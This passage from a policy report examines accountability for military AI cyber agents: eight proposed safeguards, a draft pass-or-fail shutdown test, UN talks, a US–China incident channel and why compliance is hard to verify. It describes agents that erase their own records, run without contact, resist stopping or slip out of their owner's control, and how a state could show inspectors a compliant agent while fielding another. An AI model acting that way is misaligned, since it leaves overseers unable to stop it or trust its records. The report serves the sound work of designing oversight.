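Only the last finding fits the philosophers' argument, and it describes something close to an accident. Armed forces already use weapons that sometimes kill the wrong people even when nobody was careless, so the fifth premise would rule out those weapons as well as AI agents.

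The inquiry can't choose between these findings without records, and an agent that erases itself, as the US Army plans for ECHOTRIBBLE, may leave too few. People would then escape blame because the armed force had built an agent that erased the evidence. A force that wants such an agent could name one officer before the launch to answer for whatever the agent does. This would be hard on the officer, but he could refuse the role.

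## Proposals for a common standard and how it could be checked

A written standard makes it easier to hold commanders and suppliers to account, because it sets out beforehand what each must do. In August 2026, after the presidential memorandum on hacking by private companies, Just Security published an essay listing eight safeguards for any AI agents those companies might use. The essay, by a colleague of the IAPS researchers, presents the list as a minimum that should be adjusted as methods of controlling agents improve. An armed force could adopt most of the safeguards.

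### The eight safeguards

A safeguard works as a pass-or-fail requirement if two inspectors with the same evidence would reach the same verdict.

| Safeguard | Pass or fail? | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on realistic, secure cyber ranges before use | Partly | The number of runs and violations, but not whether the range is realistic enough |
| Confidential certification by senior officials and political leaders | Procedure only | Signatures, written reasons and notice to Congress, but not whether the decision was wise |
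| Real-time monitoring | Yes | The share of staged violations that raise an alarm within a set time |
| Means to intervene, constrain or shut down, with training | Yes | Timed drills with ordinary staff |
| Tamper-proof logs | Yes | Whether a hostile team can alter an entry unnoticed, and whether the log matches the range's own record |
| A narrower set of targets | Partly | Whether each target is on the approved list, but not whether the benefit outweighs the risk |
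| Stronger penalties for companies | Yes, for the contract | Whether the contract contains them |
| Stricter reporting when an operation exceeds its limits | Partly | Whether reports arrive on time, but not whether staff missed an incident |

The easiest safeguards to test concern the equipment and staff around the agent. Those marked "partly" in the table require judgement, and a standard can only require that a named person make that judgement and write down the reasons. Under the certification proposal, committees of Congress would be told about every decision, including refusals, and the reasoning behind it. If officials had approved all 40 agents they reviewed, the committees would have grounds to ask whether certification was a formality.

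Penalties would need the most adaptation for military use. A fine costs a company money, but fining an army unit only moves public money between accounts. The nearest equivalent would be to withdraw the unit's authority to use the agent until it passes its tests again.

### A draft requirement

A pass-or-fail requirement for the means to shut an agent down might read as follows:

While the agent is working on a cyber range, the test team tells the operator on duty to stop it at a moment the team chooses. From ten seconds after that instruction, no copy of the agent may send a command to any machine. The test team checks this against the range's own traffic records. The agent passes if it stops in time in all 300 trials, including 100 in which the team has blocked the main command channel. Retraining the model or giving it a new tool cancels the pass.

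By the 3/n rule, 300 trials without a failure support a failure rate below about 1 in 100, but the 100 trials with a blocked channel support only a rate below about 3 in 100 for that situation. The ten-second limit is a choice, and it is too long for an agent that can delete a database in two seconds. A standard could set shorter limits for more destructive tools.

A government could publish this requirement because it reveals no targets or techniques. An agent designed to operate without communicating, as the US Army plans for ECHOTRIBBLE, would not meet it, so a force that wanted such an agent would have to request an exception in writing. The ability to undo what the agent has already done needs a separate test.

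### Routes to adoption

A defence ministry can act fastest by putting such requirements in an internal directive. It can then refuse to field an agent that fails, and discipline an officer who uses one anyway. But a ministry can also waive its own rules, and outsiders may never find out. Interface estimates that a US Air Force team planning a cyber operation with NATO already faces roughly 300 pages of doctrine, so a short list of tests would be more likely to affect what operators do than another long document.

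According to the Lieber Institute's panel summary, companies that sell to the Pentagon must already meet purchasing regulations on matters such as ethics, accounting and security. If those regulations also covered the law of armed conflict, suppliers would have a reason to consider it early in development. The Pentagon could also write contracts that withhold payment until an agent passes its shutdown test. However, a contract can't transfer the state's legal duties to a company, and it doesn't cover agents that an army builds itself, as Task Force Lexington does.

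Legislatures can pass laws, refuse funding and question officials over an operation only if they know about it. Deeks (2020), in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?*, explains that cyber operations are smaller than conventional wars, harder for the public to detect and less dependent on legislative support. Lawmakers therefore often struggle to learn the facts and end up trying to hold the government to account afterwards. Autonomous tools could make this worse by bringing two states close to war without advance notice. They could also shift influence from foreign and justice ministries to defence ministries.

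Deeks recommends that legislatures acquire more technical expertise and consider laws limiting how governments develop and use autonomous cyber tools. She also wants civilian officials and lawyers from several agencies to help write the rules for using them. These measures would move the debate to before launch, which suits an agent that nobody can contact afterwards.

An alliance could require a member's AI agent to pass common tests before it is allowed onto shared networks. Members have some power over one another because they want each other's tools and intelligence. Common tests would save repeated work, but they wouldn't replace national reviews, because the Lieber Institute's panel concluded that a state using an ally's AI system must still meet its own legal obligations. The tests also wouldn't cover any agent that a member keeps off those networks.

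Only an agreement between states could limit what an opponent does, but it is the hardest to enforce. If one party breaks it, the others can protest, retaliate or abandon their own promises, but no higher authority can withdraw the AI agent. A government that wants results soon should start with a directive and contracts, and give its legislature enough information to notice when officials ignore them.

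### Why the UN has two sets of talks

States discuss cyber operations and autonomous weapons in separate UN forums. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* ("The Global Mechanism in Action") traces the cyber talks to a group of government experts formed in 2004 and a working group formed in 2019, both on Russia's initiative. In late 2025 the General Assembly created a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

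The definitions also differ. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets by processing data from sensors. Campaigners mainly worry about machines that kill people. An agent that wipes a fuel database has no camera or radar and may never hurt anyone, so neither the definition nor this concern clearly covers it. Cyber diplomats concentrate on what one state does to another's networks, whatever tool it uses. Earlier bodies in both sets of talks acknowledged the overlap but did not examine autonomous weapons that operate in computer networks.

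The Global Mechanism held its first substantive meeting in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary that the UN's disarmament research institute prepared with AI tools and then checked, reports that states described AI as a force multiplier for attackers. It also reports a request to avoid duplicating UN talks on AI governance elsewhere. This request is reasonable for AI in general, but it gives diplomats another reason to leave military cyber agents to other forums. A working group on new threats to critical infrastructure, led by Australia and Egypt, would be the natural place to discuss these agents.

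States also disagreed at that first meeting about whether new rules should be binding. According to Kommersant, Russia and some others want binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, want voluntary ones.

Many outside experts can't take part in the forum, which UNIDIR (2026) calls "permanent, open and inclusive". *Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states blocked 50 of the 92 organisations that applied. One state's objection is enough to block an organisation, and Russia objected to 43. According to Kommersant, European states also rejected some Russian groups. Those excluded include security companies and people who respond to cyberattacks, who would know whether a proposed requirement could work on a real network.

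The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are held under a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), but left open whether it would be binding. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that an expert group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument without settling its legal form. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

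Russia supports binding rules for cyber operations but opposes them for autonomous weapons, while the United States opposes them for either. Merging the talks on the two subjects would probably combine the objections. It would be more realistic to ask states in each forum to declare whether the rules being discussed there cover an AI agent that chooses for itself which servers to disable.

### The US–China channel

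In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, but the US government calls the technology "super intelligence". The quoted passages don't define "incident".

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy consultant Paul Triolo says the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and probably assign technical staff. Triolo thinks an agent's unauthorised access to systems in either country is a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that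 shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

By mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to discuss the channel and standards for testing advanced models with Vice Premier He Lifeng in Shenzhen that week. Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) noted that their earlier talks had produced few tangible results.

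Bessent came back with a broader claim that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relies on the same television interview, so it doesn't confirm the claim independently. But the claim is plausible, since Xi had called in September for AI to remain "under human control", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

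As Bessent worded it, the agreement would restrict cyber agents very little. Disabling a fuel server may not count as a "major" operation. An officer who starts an agent is involved in its launch, even if the agent then works alone for a month. Even human involvement in every decision may be a weak check. *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”* (Küsters and Conradie, 2026) points out that American and Israeli officers formally had to approve the targets AI systems proposed in Iran and Gaza, and cites investigative reports and legal analysis suggesting that these checks did not work as intended.

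### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors can check a missile agreement partly by counting silos, which are large and stay in one place. An AI agent is a set of files that a technician can copy in minutes and keep on a drive in a desk. A government could show inspectors an agent that meets the standard and use a different one. Comparing the agents' digital fingerprints would reveal the switch only if the inspectors could also examine the agent in use, and no armed force will let an opponent do that.

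Inspecting a cyber agent can also make it ineffective, whereas a missile still works after an inspector has counted it. To find out whether an agent leaves hospitals alone, inspectors would have to run it against a test network and watch what it does. They would see which software flaws it uses, and an opponent who learned of those flaws could fix them in its own systems within days.

A standard could instead require every agent to leave a signed record on each machine it enters. The victim could then prove who had acted, which would defeat any operation that depends on anonymity. Signed records also wouldn't show that a state complies in all its operations, because it could sign the respectable ones and leave the others unsigned.

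A sealed log would let a trusted third party check an armed force's records without making them public. Each day, the force would publish a short fingerprint calculated from its secret log. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents. If another state later accused the force of attacking a hospital, it could show the log to the third party, who could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had altered the log since the fingerprint was published. But the fingerprint can't prove that the log was complete, and the accused state would decide whether to open it.

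### Partial answers

National auditors with security clearances could check an agent without revealing it to other states. They would need permission to see targets and techniques, and should report to someone outside the command that uses the agent. They could run the shutdown test, try to alter the logs, and compare the version in service with the version that passed the checks. A legislature and close allies might trust their verdict. An opponent would have little reason to, since the same government pays the auditors and the operators.

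States can judge each other's conduct without seeing any code. A government could declare principles, such as those for responsible offensive operations, and other states could compare them with what happens on their own networks. The principles need to be specific. Interface criticises the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure because states define the term differently. Germany's legal definition includes only some of its hospitals, so a strict reader could conclude that disrupting a small one is acceptable under the norm.

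Interface proposes seven "red flags" that mark an operation as irresponsible, including physical harm to people and loss of operational control. Harm to people counts regardless of the operators' intentions. This rule suits AI agents well because a government couldn't escape criticism by arguing that its agent had malfunctioned.

Judging states by their conduct has drawbacks. It works only after someone has suffered harm, and the victim has to work out who was responsible. A careless state may also avoid causing harm by luck. If its agent causes serious harm in 1 operation in 100, the state has an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of completing 20 operations without causing any.

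Notifying other states of incidents could limit the harm in the meantime. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, quoted by VOA, distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. A military agent that strays from a fuel depot's network into a hospital's is partly both, because the state that launched it meant to attack the depot but not the hospital. That state would have to admit to the operation to warn the hospital's government. Even if it shared only what defenders need to recognise and stop the agent, this would also help them find the agent's other copies. States will therefore probably report accidents at their companies more readily than accidents in their own operations.

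### The competition objection

US Army officials argue that fear of AI shouldn't slow its adoption. Brandon Pugh told a conference in October 2026 that "we can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", according to MeriTalk. Lieutenant General Eubank said on the same panel that everyone should "just embrace it". Neither rejected all limits, since Eubank's command keeps a human in the loop for now. But their concern about falling behind supports a broader argument against a common standard.

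Every limit makes operations harder. Waiting for approval gives defenders time, and avoiding hospital machines rules out some routes. An army that accepts such limits faces these difficulties in every operation, but it benefits only if its opponent also complies, which nobody can check. The opponent can also use the published limits to plan its defence. If the first side to get into a network can lock the other out, even a small delay may decide the outcome. The army that accepted the limits may then lose to one that will treat civilians as it likes.

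Even supporters of limits accept part of this argument. Küsters and Conradie want strong human control over military AI, but they consider unilateral limits strategically defensible only alongside verifiable international commitments. Just Security concedes that America's adversaries "will not wait" to use AI in cyber operations.

The best reply to the competition objection is that an agent its owner can't control endangers the owner. It may cut off its own side's fuel server, spread back through software that both sides use, or fall under enemy control. Armies fit safety devices to shells whether or not the enemy does, and they have the same reason to want tests, monitoring, a working stop command and reliable logs for their agents. The objection largely fails for these safeguards, because an army that can trust its agents can also use them more often.

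The reply is weaker where the harm falls on other people. Suppose an agent without limits succeeds in 600 of 1,000 missions and causes ten serious accidents, while one with limits succeeds in 540 and causes one. The limits cost 60 successes and prevent nine accidents. If every accident harms the owner, a self-interested army should accept the limits whenever an accident costs it more than

60 ÷ 9 ≈ 7 successes.

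If only one accident in five harms the owner, the limits prevent just 1.8 accidents that it cares about, and the threshold rises to

60 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 33 successes.

These figures are invented, but the difference between them is the harm to foreign patients and neutral companies, which self-interest leaves out.

The reply also fails with a government that expects to lose a war and will take almost any risk to avoid defeat. A state with few computer networks has less to fear from code that spreads. A commander may also discount the danger if he gets credit for a successful mission and another department must repair the damage.

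Governments therefore need other reasons to accept limits that mainly protect outsiders. The law of armed conflict protects civilians even if the enemy ignores it, and allies may refuse to share intelligence with an army that doesn't comply. These reasons will persuade only some governments.

Governments can take some protective measures without their opponents' agreement. Dubber and Lazar urge them to keep military cyber agents out of the hands of rogue actors, develop defences that can weaken an agent nobody controls, and give essential services backups that work without computers. A waterworks whose staff can open the valves by hand is better protected against both an enemy's agent and one that its own country's military has lost control of.
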